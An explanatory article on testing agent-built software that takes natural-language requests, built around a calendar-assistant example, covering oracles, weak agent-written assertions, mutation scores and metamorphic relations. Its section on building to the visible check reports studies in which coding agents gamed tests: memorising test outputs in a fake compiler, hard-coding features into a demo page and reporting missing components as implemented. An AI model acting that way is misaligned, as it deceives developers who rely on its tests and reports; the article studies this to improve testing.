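# Testing agent-built software that takes natural-language requests when no oracle exists

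## What is an oracle, and why do natural-language requests lack one?

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and deciding whether it behaved correctly. Testers call whatever they rely on for that decision an oracle. It may be a number stored in a file, a formula, another program, or a person looking at the screen.

The simplest oracle is a stored answer: a fixture-based test runs a stored input and compares the result with a stored expected output. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, gives a typical example for a sorting function, with input [1, 3, 2] and expected output [1, 2, 3]. Such a test requires someone to write down the right answer in advance, and often nobody can. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) describe a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is trivial to check that the returned path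 consists of real links, but in any network of realistic size it is difficult to check that no shorter path exists, so they conclude that the program has no practical oracle. The difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input is called the oracle problem.

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise code from a description, and they now build whole programs. A program is agent-built if such an agent wrote most of its code and, usually, most of its tests. When the program accepts open-ended requests in ordinary language, its tests cover only a handful of the sentences a user may type, and nobody can list the right response to all the others.

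Researchers worked on the oracle problem for decades before coding agents existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the judgement of correctness comes from. The largest group, 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, where people state conditions in a formal language or as assertions in the code, and a tool checks the program's behaviour against them.

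Another 245 concern derived oracles, which judge correctness using something that already exists, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. A tester can also run two implementations, written independently by different teams, on the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one implementation has a fault. Another option is to compare several runs of the same program. In a network whose links work in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can check that the two results match without knowing the correct distance.

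Implicit oracles (76 publications) rely on signs of trouble, such as a crash or a memory leak, that can be recognized without knowing the program's purpose. The remaining 56 publications cover ways to reduce the work of judging results when no automatic oracle is available and a person has to do it.

Any of these can be wrong. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner calls oracles heuristic devices, which are useful for making decisions but sometimes lead to the wrong one.

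### A calendar assistant and its stages

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to build a calendar assistant. The assistant answers questions such as "What meetings do I have with Ana this week?" and carries out instructions such as "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon". Say that today is Monday 7 December 2026 and the dentist appointment is in the calendar for Tuesday at 10am. The instruction passes through five stages.

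1. Text: the program receives the sentence, a string of characters.
2. Interpretation: the program works out that the operation is a move, that the event is the one titled "Dentist", and that the target is 10 December, some time between noon and early evening.
3. Action: the program turns this into a structured operation, for instance `move_event(id=41, start="2026-12-10T14:00")`.
4. Changed calendar: event 41 now starts on Thursday at 2pm. Its length is the same as before, and every other event is where it was.
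5. Reply: the user reads "Your dentist appointment is now on Thursday at 2pm."

A fault can occur at any stage while the other stages appear correct. The software may interpret the request correctly but choose a time that is off by an hour because of a time zone error. It may also report a move that it never made in the calendar. The question about Ana goes through the same stages, but its action is a search, so the calendar must not change, and the user can judge the result only from the reply.

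A tester can check the action and the calendar as well as the reply. Barr and colleagues count the state of a database among the things a tester may observe, and the contents of its tables among the things a tester may set. Both apply to the calendar. The action and the calendar are structured data, so they are far easier to compare than two English sentences. But the input includes more than the request, since the right action for "Thursday afternoon" depends on today's date and on what the calendar already holds.

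The agent could build the interpretation stage in two ways. It could write fixed rules, such as a list of verbs that signal a move, a pattern that recognises times, and a small grammar for dates. An assistant built this way gives the same action every time for the same sentence, calendar and date. It fails when a user's wording matches no rule, or matches a rule written for something else. These failures are repeatable, and the developer can find the faulty line and fix it.

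The agent could instead write a program that sends the sentence and a description of the available actions to a language model, which returns an action. This assistant copes with far more wordings, but its failures are harder to identify. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, lists the traits that make language models hard to test. Identical prompts may produce different responses, sometimes even under settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour may change when the prompt is paraphrased or reformatted. The output may be fluent and false, which in a calendar could mean a confident reply about a meeting that does not exist. The failures are also harder to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a developer can add guardrails or reword the prompt, but the root cause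 may be in the model's parameters, which the developer cannot change.

Mixtures are possible, for example a model that extracts the phrase "Thursday afternoon" and hand-written rules that turn it into a date.

### Where stored expectations run out

A fixture for the assistant takes a few lines. This one fixes the date, starts from an empty calendar and stores one expected event:

```python
def test_book_dentist():
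    cal = Calendar(today="2026-12-07")   # a Monday
    assistant(cal, "Book the dentist on Thursday at 3pm")
    assert cal.events == [Event("Dentist", "2026-12-10 15:00")]
```

Suppose the agent chose fixed rules, and its rule for times looks for one or two digits followed by "am" or "pm". The test passes. Then a user in Dublin types "Book the dentist, half three Thursday". The sentence contains no digits and no "pm", so the rule finds no time. Depending on what the agent wrote for that case, the assistant creates an all-day event, falls back on a default hour or returns an error. A slightly more ambitious rule that converts "three" to 3 would be worse, because it would book 3:00 for an appointment at 3:30 and confirm it politely. (A German speaker translating *halb drei* word for word would also type "half three", and would mean 2:30.)

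Existing calendar programs also get dates wrong. In *Scheduling questions, one on topic and one off-topic*, Moström (2018) told a mailing list that BusyCal had taken the word "Friday" from a line about a seminar and put the event on that same day. It belonged in the following week, where another program, Calendar, had correctly placed it. This is one user's anecdote, but a fixture for some other sentence would never catch this kind of fault.

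The developer can add a fixture for "half three", but many more would have to follow. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously choose for objects in five application areas. In every case, two people favoured the same term with a probability below 0.20. That figure is for a single term, and a request involves several word choices. Five verbs (book, schedule, add, put in, set up), four names for the appointment, four ways to indicate Thursday and five ways to write half past three combine into 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 400 sentences for one action, before counting misspellings, changes of word order or additions such as "could you please".

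All 400 have the same correct action, so the answer is known here, but nobody can list all the sentences. The agent is poorly placed to list them because it may well overlook the same wordings when writing the tests as it did when writing the rules. Paying people to collect and label requests is also inadequate, at least for software that calls a language model. Terragni argues that real confidence in such software often requires millions of test inputs, more than anyone can afford to label. He adds that teams building on a ready-made model usually have no labelled data to test with, because they never had to gather training data.

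Other requests have several acceptable responses. "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon" allows 2pm, 2:30 or 4pm if those slots are free, and arguably allows asking the user which one to take. A fixture stores only one of these responses, whereas a specification, as Pierce (2026) describes it in the slides *Properties for the People*, characterises the allowed behaviours.

Barr and colleagues describe these failures by comparing a real oracle *D* with a perfect oracle *G* that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, written *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), where *a* is a record of what the tester did and observed. *D* is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, written *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). A fixture that stores 2pm is sound for the dentist request but badly incomplete, because it fails an assistant that properly chose 2:30. If the developer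 loosens it to accept any time on Thursday, it is no longer sound, because it passes an assistant that moves the appointment to 8am. They note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

The hardest requests are those where people disagree about the meaning. *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution* reports an experiment with a sentence any calendar assistant might receive. The researchers told 208 fluent English speakers in the United States that next Wednesday's meeting had been "moved forward two days" and asked for the new day. Of these, 61% said Friday and 39% said Monday. The sample excluded people who gave any other answer, so the real spread may be a little wider. The split also depended on the day people answered. Of the 87 people who answered on a Friday, 62 chose Friday, compared with 64 of the 121 who answered on a Monday. *To each their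 own*, a review of research on how people picture time, describes the same pattern, with "Friday" answers becoming more common as Friday approaches.

Many ordinary scheduling phrases have this defect. Antidote (2020) considers an invitation for "next Saturday" sent on Tuesday 2 June, which many native speakers take to mean 13 June and others 6 June. The ambiguity mostly disappears if the sender waits until Friday 5 June. Merriam-Webster's *The Ambiguity of Pushing 'Up' and 'Back'* describes a request to "move up" a noon meeting by an hour, which leaves participants unsure whether to come at 11 or at 1. Such requests have no correct value to store in a test fixture. Whichever day the developer chose for "next Saturday", a sizeable share of users would call the result a fault, and the best response may be to ask the user which day they meant.

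### Judging a response without an expected answer

Most of the established oracles give little help with the calendar assistant. An implicit oracle catches crashes, but the assistant can book the wrong day without crashing. A second assistant, built separately, might expose the "half three" fault if its rules happened to cover the phrase. For "next Saturday", though, two assistants could choose different dates and both be reasonable. A complete formal specification would have to define the meaning of every English request, and Barr and colleagues describe natural languages as inherently ambiguous. A person can judge nearly any single response, but judging very many takes too much work.

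The remaining option is to check for less than full correctness. Barr and colleagues call an oracle partial when it covers only some inputs or some aspects of behaviour. Two kinds of partial oracle work without a list of expected answers.

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a known way. For example, sin *x* = sin(π − *x*), so a tester who does not know the sine of 1.234 can run a sine program on 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. Any difference beyond rounding error reveals a fault.

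A property is a condition that must hold for every valid input, not just for chosen examples. For example, whatever list of numbers a sorting program receives, no element in its output may be larger than the one after it.

In a 1998 report, Chen and colleagues proposed building new tests from related runs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) made properties a practical tool by presenting a program that checks a property on 100 randomly generated inputs by default and prints any input that breaks it. The human tester still has to think of the property and supply it as a criterion that a machine can check.

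Such a criterion is more useful when it rules out more wrong programs. A sine program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the relation above, and a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the ordering property. At the other extreme, Claessen and Hughes show that two laws completely determine the function that reverses a list: reversing a one-element list changes nothing, and reversing list A joined to list B gives B reversed followed by A reversed. A program that obeys both laws on every finite list is correct, and checking them requires no stored expected outputs. Requests in English have no such compact set of laws, so a tester has to look for relations and properties that each rule out some wrong responses.

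## Why do an agent's own tests pass when real requests fail?

When a developer asks a coding agent for a calendar assistant, the agent usually writes the tests along with the program and keeps working until those tests pass. The tests are therefore expected to pass even if the assistant fails on real requests. The agent may have misread the specification and put the same mistake into both the code and the tests. The tests may check too little of each result to catch a fault. Or the agent may have written code that passes the visible tests but doesn't do what the developer asked for.

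No published study appears to have measured how often agent-built software that takes open-ended requests passes the agent's own tests but fails on real requests. The closest, *Agent-Native by Design* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026), compared a new programming language with existing tools by having two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build five applications around language models. It counted the tokens (units of text) the agents used and checked whether the finished applications met shared quality requirements, but it did not measure whether the agents' own tests predicted success on unseen requests. The relevant measurements come from conventional software such as command-line tools, databases and user-interface components, where researchers can establish the correct behaviour and hide some of the tests from the agent.

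### When code and tests share a misreading

Suppose the specification says that users can "move up" a meeting, and the agent takes this to mean later. The code moves a noon meeting to 1pm, and the test passes because it expects 1pm. More tests based on the same reading would not catch the mistake. An agent can also copy mistakes into its tests when it writes them from finished code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which language models often recorded a program's existing behavior as the expected result, so the tests passed even when that behavior was a bug.

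Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, give the most detailed account of programs that passed such tests and were then put to real use. At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, they had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities in C. These ranged from some of the smallest, such as `cat`, which prints files, to some of the largest, such as `make`, which reads build instructions from a file and runs the steps needed to compile software. The agents worked from the published manuals and could neither read nor run the existing programs.

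One agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and a test suite. The researchers added public tests where they existed. Other agents designed the program and wrote it one checklist item at a time until the whole suite passed. A fresh agent then audited the result against the manual, and another searched it for security defects. Whenever an audit found a serious problem, the program went back for repair.

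The new `make` passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL, SQLite and FFmpeg. The builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

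The code, the agent-written tests and the audits were all based on the same manual and checklist, so a feature that an agent misunderstood at the start could be wrong in all of them. Shafique and colleagues do not sort the faults in `make` by cause, so the result may reflect omissions and weak tests as well as misreadings. They also found that the manuals sometimes contradicted themselves or disagreed with the original programs. When that happened, a person could run the original utility to see what it did, but the developer of a new calendar assistant has no original program to check.

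Shafique and colleagues fuzz tested the human-written and agent-written versions of each utility, feeding them large numbers of random or mutated inputs and counting a failure when a program crashed or hung. They had barred the agents from using fuzz testing during development. The tests exposed 19 distinct failures in the human-written versions and 5 in the agent-written ones. The agent's version had fewer failures for five of the utilities and the same number for the other five.

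Some of that advantage came from better design. The agent's `make` limits how deeply macros can expand, whereas the standard version can recurse until it crashes. In other cases the agent's version simply did less. Its shell, `dash`, avoided one crash by rejecting an unusual construct that the original tries to process. Its file-transfer program, `tnftp`, avoided another because it never sets a language and character encoding, and as a result it silently discards non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. (A calendar assistant with that habit could not find a meeting with Zoë.)

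The two findings are compatible because this kind of fuzz testing relies on an implicit oracle, which would not detect a `make` that exits cleanly without building the kernel.

### Assertions that notice too little

Another of the Wisconsin utilities, the text viewer `less`, accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. Better tests should have caught this fault, but it survived four audits and a suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Shafique and colleagues found that in some cases a test checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything.

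The equivalent for the calendar assistant looks like this:

```python
def test_move_dentist():
    cal = Calendar(today="2026-12-07",
                   events=[Event("Dentist", "2026-12-08 10:00")])
    reply = assistant(cal, "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday at 2pm")
    assert reply is not None
```

This test passes if the assistant moves the appointment to the wrong day, deletes it or leaves it alone, so long as it replies.

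Banik and colleagues looked for such tests in 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 public GitHub projects. They combined all the changes to each test file within a pull request, which gave 86,156 patches, and classified the added lines by the strongest kind of check they contained. Five categories count as weak: no assertion at all, a check that something exists, a bare true-or-false check, a check that one piece of code called another, and a comparison with a saved snapshot of earlier output. Three count as strong: a value comparison; a check for an error, a type or a contained item; and a combination of two or more strong kinds. Banik and colleagues classified 80.2% of the patches as weak.

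That figure probably overstates the problem. A patch that changes three lines of an existing test file may contain no assertion because the file already has enough. For newly created files, where the patch is the whole file, the share classed as strong ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The figure also describes agents as they were from December 2024 to July 2025. And the classification is based on the form of the code, so it can err in either direction. A comparison with the wrong value counts as strong, while `assert no_overlaps(cal.events)` would presumably count as weak, though it could be a very good check.

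#### Mutation score

A more direct way to judge a test suite is to plant faults and see whether it notices them. A tester makes many mutants of a correct program and runs the suite on each one. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants.

Only tests that pass on the correct program count, since a test that always fails would kill everything.

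Suppose there are four mutants of the calendar assistant. The first starts every event an hour late, the second confirms a move without saving it, the third shortens any event it moves, and the fourth handles only the first event when a request names two. The test above kills none of them. If the developer adds a check that the appointment now starts at 2pm on Thursday, the test kills the first two, for a mutation score of 50%. Also checking the appointment's length would kill the third, but killing the fourth takes a request that names two events, because no check on a one-event request could reveal its bug.

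*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) applied this measure to 165 open-source command-line applications. Each agent had to write a complete test suite from only a written specification, typically about 5,600 words long. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, each breaking a single requirement, and a reference suite that killed them all. Of the six agents tested, the one running Claude Opus 5 did best, with test suites that killed 55.5% of the mutants. The one running GPT-6 Astra reached 50.1%, and the other four stayed below 40%.

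Misreading the specification explains little of why an agent's own tests miss these failures. The correct program passed 96.1% of the tests written with Opus 5, and the programs Opus 5 wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. When Egashira and colleagues let another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run the correct program while writing its tests, its score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

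The missed mutants show both of the gaps in the calendar example. The code-search tool ast-grep must accept several files in one command, and one mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite missed it because its tests only ever supplied one file. Another mutant generated a command-completion script for the wrong shell. Opus 5's suite tested that feature but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, and the wrong script passed both checks. In a comparison of single and combined suites, Opus 5's suite alone killed 54% of the mutants, and adding the suites of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to only 59%.

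These specifications were unusually precise, because Egashira and colleagues had derived them from the reference tests and revised them until little ambiguity remained. When they replaced the specifications for 30 of the applications with the developers' own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score on those applications fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and the share of its tests that passed on the correct program fell from 86.7% to 75.4%. So misreadings do matter when the specification is of ordinary quality, and a developer's description of a calendar assistant may well be less detailed than that documentation.

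A mutation score also depends on how subtle the mutants are. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks and used a crude mutant, replacing the code under test with a stub that does nothing. Agents passed this check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they satisfied experienced engineers' list of what the tests had to cover, and even the top models missed edge cases. *TestSuiteBench* uses subtler mutants, 73% of which fail exactly one reference test, so they may be harder to catch than the faults programmers typically make.

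#### Tests that build their own setup

In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests from structured English requirements for eight open-source projects, without seeing the code that fulfilled those requirements. To succeed, a test had to pass on the real program and kill every mutant that the developers' own test kills. The agent setup with the most passing tests produced a passing test for 82.8% of the 2,051 requirements evaluated, but met both conditions for only 33.8%.

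The criterion is strict, since the passing tests from that setup reproduced 91% of the developers' kills on average. But relaxing it to 95% of the kills only raises the success rate to 53.9%.

Much of the shortfall came from how the tests prepared their data. One of the projects, python-docx, is a library for Word documents, and its developers often test it by opening a stored sample document. Where they had done so, agents' tests met the criterion in 81.8% of cases when they also opened a stored document, but in only 24.6% when they built the needed state in code. In one example, the agent's test created a style object directly and killed only 10 of the 110 mutants that the developers' test killed.

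A hand-made object can bypass the code that reads a real file, and it contains only the details the agent thought to include. When Qi and colleagues told agents to use the project's own setup, success rose by 6 to 15 points, which suggests that the shortcut causes missed faults and isn't just more common in difficult tasks. In `test_move_dentist`, the calendar holds one plain event. A calendar exported from somebody's account would have repeating meetings, all-day events and guests in other time zones, any of which might break the move.

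The other common problem was an expected result that the requirement never stated. In 25 cases from a software kit for the Algorand blockchain, the requirement named a few fields of a response, while the developers' test compared the whole response. Of 320 passing agent tests for these cases, only 9 caught every fault that the developers' test caught. The calendar has the same problem, because a specification will say that the appointment moves to Thursday, but probably not that every other event must stay where it is.

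### Building to the visible check

An agent that can run a test suite as often as it likes may end up serving the suite. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, visible tests cover joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test asks for both in one query. The specification requires all of it, so a correct program passes both suites. The measure is

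gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates varied widely. It tended to grow with the size of the program, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the length of a reference solution. The gap never exceeded 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 for tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. One agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table and returned memorised results.

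Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. That describes the fake compiler, but probably not every case. A database that cannot join and group in the same query may simply be unfinished. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the cause were lack of skill.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined the delivered code as well as the scores. The researchers asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a React data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. The original code served as the specification, so the agent had no written requirements to misread.

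The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for instance by clicking a column header to sort the rows. A browser test needs a page that uses the library, so the tests ran on a demo page. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests at will and see each test's name and result, but not its code. In six of those twelve, the researchers also told the agents to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal.

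Without access to the 222 tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. The agents had relied on their own unit tests, which never exercised the table's interactive behaviour. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth run, the agent never ran the tests and its library scored 161. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo page used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs, the agent had written at least one of these functions directly into the demo page, and the library's version was unused or missing.

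| Access to the 222 tests | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: runs bypassing the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, "not as the goal" | 222 | 0 of 3 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without that instruction | 222 | 2 of 3 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run that had scored 222, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In an Opus 4.7 run with the same score, 12 of the 29 failed, as they should when the page depends on the library. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, but reported the table components as implemented. One agent had stated that it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness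 can observe".

These 18 runs of one task show that the behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. It could also happen with the calendar assistant. If the developer supplies twenty sample sentences and a demo page, an agent could pass the check with rules that fit those sentences, perhaps in code that only the demo page runs.

### Carrying the evidence over to ordinary language

Applying these results to a calendar assistant assumes that agents test sentences roughly as they test commands, with one or two typical inputs per feature and few combinations. That seems likely. The request "Move the dentist to Thursday and tell Ana" combines two features, much as a database query does when it joins tables and groups rows.

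It also assumes that the two kinds of software start from comparable specifications. The agents that wrote `make` had a manual covering its full language, and the agents in *Building to the Test* had working source code. An agent building a calendar assistant may have only a paragraph, in which case shared misreadings are likely to be more frequent than in these studies.

The findings should apply more directly to an assistant built on fixed rules than to one that calls a language model. A narrow test suite might do less harm with a model, but a single pass is weaker evidence than it is for `make` because the model's responses can vary.

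Zhao and colleagues could subtract one pass rate from another because every hidden test had a stored correct result. Many user requests have no such result to compare with, so nobody can compute the gap for them this way.

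## How can a metamorphic relation test a request with no known answer?

People disagree about which date a calendar assistant should choose for "Book lunch with Ana next Saturday". But "Next Saturday, book lunch with Ana" means the same thing, so the assistant should choose the same date for both. A tester can run both requests on identical calendars and compare the dates. If one lunch is booked for 12 December and the other for 19 December, one of them is wrong, whichever reading of "next Saturday" is right.

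### Definition and procedure

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. For a program *f* and two or more inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ,

*I*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *O*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

Whenever the input relation *I* holds among the inputs, the output relation *O* must hold among the outputs. A violation is a test result in which *I* holds and *O* does not. For the calendar assistant, the input includes today's date and the existing calendar, and the output includes the action and the changed calendar.

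The test itself takes five steps.

1. Choose a source request, along with a date and a calendar.
2. Transform it into a follow-up request, for example by moving "next Saturday" to the front.
3. Run the assistant on both requests, each time on a fresh copy of the calendar.
4. Compare the two outputs. The procedure that decides whether they count as the same is called the comparator.
5. Report a violation if the output relation does not hold.

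In code, the lunch example contains no expected date:

```python
def test_next_saturday_word_order():
    a = Calendar(today="2026-12-07")
    b = Calendar(today="2026-12-07")
    assistant(a, "Book lunch with Ana next Saturday")
    assistant(b, "Next Saturday, book lunch with Ana")
    assert a.events == b.events
```

A violation shows that at least one of the runs went wrong, but not which one. A pass shows only that the two runs agree.

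Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 1998 to get more out of tests that had already passed, which testers usually set aside. They assumed that the program still had a fault despite its correct-looking output, and used that output to design the next test. In one example, a program reports that the shortest route from *c* to *a* runs through *d* and *b* and has length 34. The tester then asks for the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, which must add up to 34. This check fails in the faulty program they describe because the program sometimes replaces a short distance with a longer one as it explores the network.

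The follow-up inputs here depend on the route the program returned, so this example needs a slightly broader definition of a metamorphic relation, such as the one Zheng and colleagues give, in which a relation may involve inputs and outputs together. The same method works for a calendar assistant. If the assistant answers that the user is meeting Ana on Tuesday at 3pm, then "What do I have on Tuesday at 3pm?" must return that meeting.

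An agent's own passing fixtures can therefore serve as source requests with no extra work. Terragni points out that a relation, once defined, applies to any number of source requests. Chen and colleagues also proposed using the method on software already in service, provided that the new tests do not modify live data. A tester could safely ask extra questions about a user's real calendar, but should try moves and cancellations on a copy.

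### Six kinds of relation

Suppose again that today is Monday 7 December 2026 and the dentist appointment is on Tuesday at 10am.

An equivalence relation requires the same result when the transformation preserves meaning. "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday at 3:30pm" and, for a user in Dublin, "Move my dentist appointment to half three on Thursday" must leave identical calendars. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lists other such transformations for AI agents, including reordering the constraints, adding irrelevant information, changing the date format, and replacing a date with "tomorrow". The transformation can also apply to the calendar. Renaming an unrelated event or storing the events in a different order should not affect where the dentist appointment goes.

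Changing the meaning of a request gives a difference relation. If the tester replaces "Thursday" with "Friday", the appointment must start exactly one day later and nothing else may differ, including its title, its length and every other event. The agent-written tests described earlier tended to leave these unchecked. The relation depends on the date of the request. On a Monday, the coming Friday is the day after the coming Thursday, but on a Friday, the coming Thursday is six days away and "Friday" might mean today. The tester should also check that both slots are free, or the assistant may reasonably suggest another time.

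Questions allow relations between lists. Tu and Lee (2025), in *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems*, set out seven patterns for programs that search a database. One of them is a subset relation, in which adding a condition can only remove results:

results(*A* and *B*) ⊆ results(*A*).

In one paper's example, every image a search engine returns for "funny dogs" should also be a result for "dogs". Similarly, every meeting the assistant lists for "Thursday after noon" must be in its list for "Thursday".

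A union relation splits a question into parts. The meetings for "Monday and Tuesday" must be Monday's meetings plus Tuesday's:

results(*A* or *B*) = results(*A*) ∪ results(*B*).

Here "and" means a logical "or", because a meeting qualifies if it falls on either day. In "meetings with Ana and Ben", it may mean that both must attend, so a tester cannot write the relation from the wording alone. Instructions can be split in the same way, so "Cancel the dentist and lunch with Ana" should have the same effect as two separate cancellations.

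In a reversal relation, a second request undoes the first. If the user books a dentist appointment for Thursday and then cancels it, the calendar must return to its original state. Suppose the calendar already had a dentist appointment on Tuesday, and the assistant cancels the first event it finds titled "Dentist". It would delete Tuesday's appointment and leave Thursday's, so the comparison would fail. Another test moves the Tuesday appointment to Thursday and then back to "Tuesday at 10am". The comparator should ignore details such as the time of the last edit. A second request cannot undo every action, such as emailing an invitation.

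The last kind is a time shift. The tester moves today's date and all events by seven days, then repeats the request. The resulting calendar must match the original result, with every event moved by seven days. With the clock set back a week to Monday 30 November, "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday at 3:30pm" should put the appointment on 3 December instead of 10 December. An assistant that adds three to the day number without carrying into the next month would try to book 33 November.

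This relation is also invalid for requests tied to the end of a month. "The last Friday of the month" is 25 December whether the user asks on 7 or 14 December, so a correct assistant would violate the relation. The same is true of requests that name a fixed date, such as "10 December".

Clock changes cause a different problem. Irish clocks go forward on Sunday 28 March 2027, so a 3pm meeting in Dublin is at 15:00 UTC on Thursday 25 March but at 14:00 UTC a week later. Adding 168 hours to the first meeting would put the second at 4pm, so the shift has to use local calendar days. Even then, a request for "Sunday at 1:30am" has no valid equivalent on 28 March, because the clocks skip from 1am to 2am.

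### Comparing replies, actions and calendars

Replies are harder to compare than actions or calendars because different strings can mean the same thing, such as "Your dentist appointment is now on Thursday at 2pm" and "Done, the dentist is at 14:00 on Thursday". For free text, Cho and colleagues used a small language model that scores how similar two texts are. They treated texts as equivalent above a score of 0.8 and as different below 0.4, thresholds they chose by examining preliminary results by hand. Terragni notes that such a score effectively becomes part of the oracle. The score might work poorly for a calendar, because "Thursday at 2pm" and "Thursday at 3pm" are different times but differ by only one character.

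A program can compare the actions from two runs field by field, but different actions may have the same effect. One run might call `move_event`, while the other deletes the appointment and creates an identical one at the new time. Comparing the resulting calendars, ignoring internal event numbers, avoids reporting this difference as a failure.

Researchers face the same choice in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL database query. They can compare the text of two queries or the results of running them. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, comparing results is the better way to tell whether two queries mean the same thing.

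Gupta applied this principle to language-model agents that book meetings, arrange travel and handle orders. Two requests form a metamorphic pair if they should lead to the same final state, whatever steps the agent takes and however it words its answer. In tests with 20 tasks, agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time on the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. However, each task had its own check of whether the agent had reached the goal, so these tests had an oracle.

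Comparing results can also miss errors. If nothing starts between 2pm and 3pm, "meetings after 2pm" and "meetings after 3pm" return the same list, so an assistant that confuses the two requests still passes the test. The test calendar needs enough events that the interpretations a tester cares about return different results.

Exact comparison is too strict for requests with several acceptable results. For "Thursday afternoon", the comparator should check only that both times fall within that afternoon. (A language model may also vary its answer to an identical request, which requires further precautions.)

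### Why a useful set mixes kinds

An assistant that replies "I can't help" to every request satisfies every equivalence relation, because its output never changes. It also satisfies the subset and union relations, since all its lists are empty, and the reversal and time-shift relations, since it never changes the calendar. It fails only the difference relation, because replacing Thursday with Friday in the request doesn't change its reply.

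The table extends this exercise to eight faulty assistants, each with only the fault listed. It applies the six relations in the examples above, using the "half three" pair for equivalence, the move to Thursday and back for reversal, and the shift to 30 November. The relations compare calendars or lists of meetings, not replies. Each fault violates exactly one relation.

| Fault in the assistant | Relation violated |
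|---|---|
| Replies "I can't help" to everything | Difference |
| Confirms a move without saving it | Difference |
| Finds no time in "half three" | Equivalence |
| Starts every event it moves an hour late | Reversal |
| Shortens every event it moves | Reversal |
| Searches only the first day when a question names two | Union |
| Treats "Thursday after noon" as any afternoon | Subset |
| Does not carry dates into the next month | Time shift |

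The hour-late fault shows why testing for equivalence is often not enough. Both phrasings put the appointment at 4:30, so the equivalence test passes. The reversal test exposes the error because it compares the final calendar with the original, where the appointment is known to start at 10am.

Some faults would pass all six tests. For example, an assistant that ignores "after noon" returns the same list for both Thursday questions, so it passes because every list is a subset of itself. Another of Tu and Lee's patterns would expose this fault, because it requires the lists for "Thursday before noon" and "Thursday after noon" to have no meetings in common, except any that run across midday.

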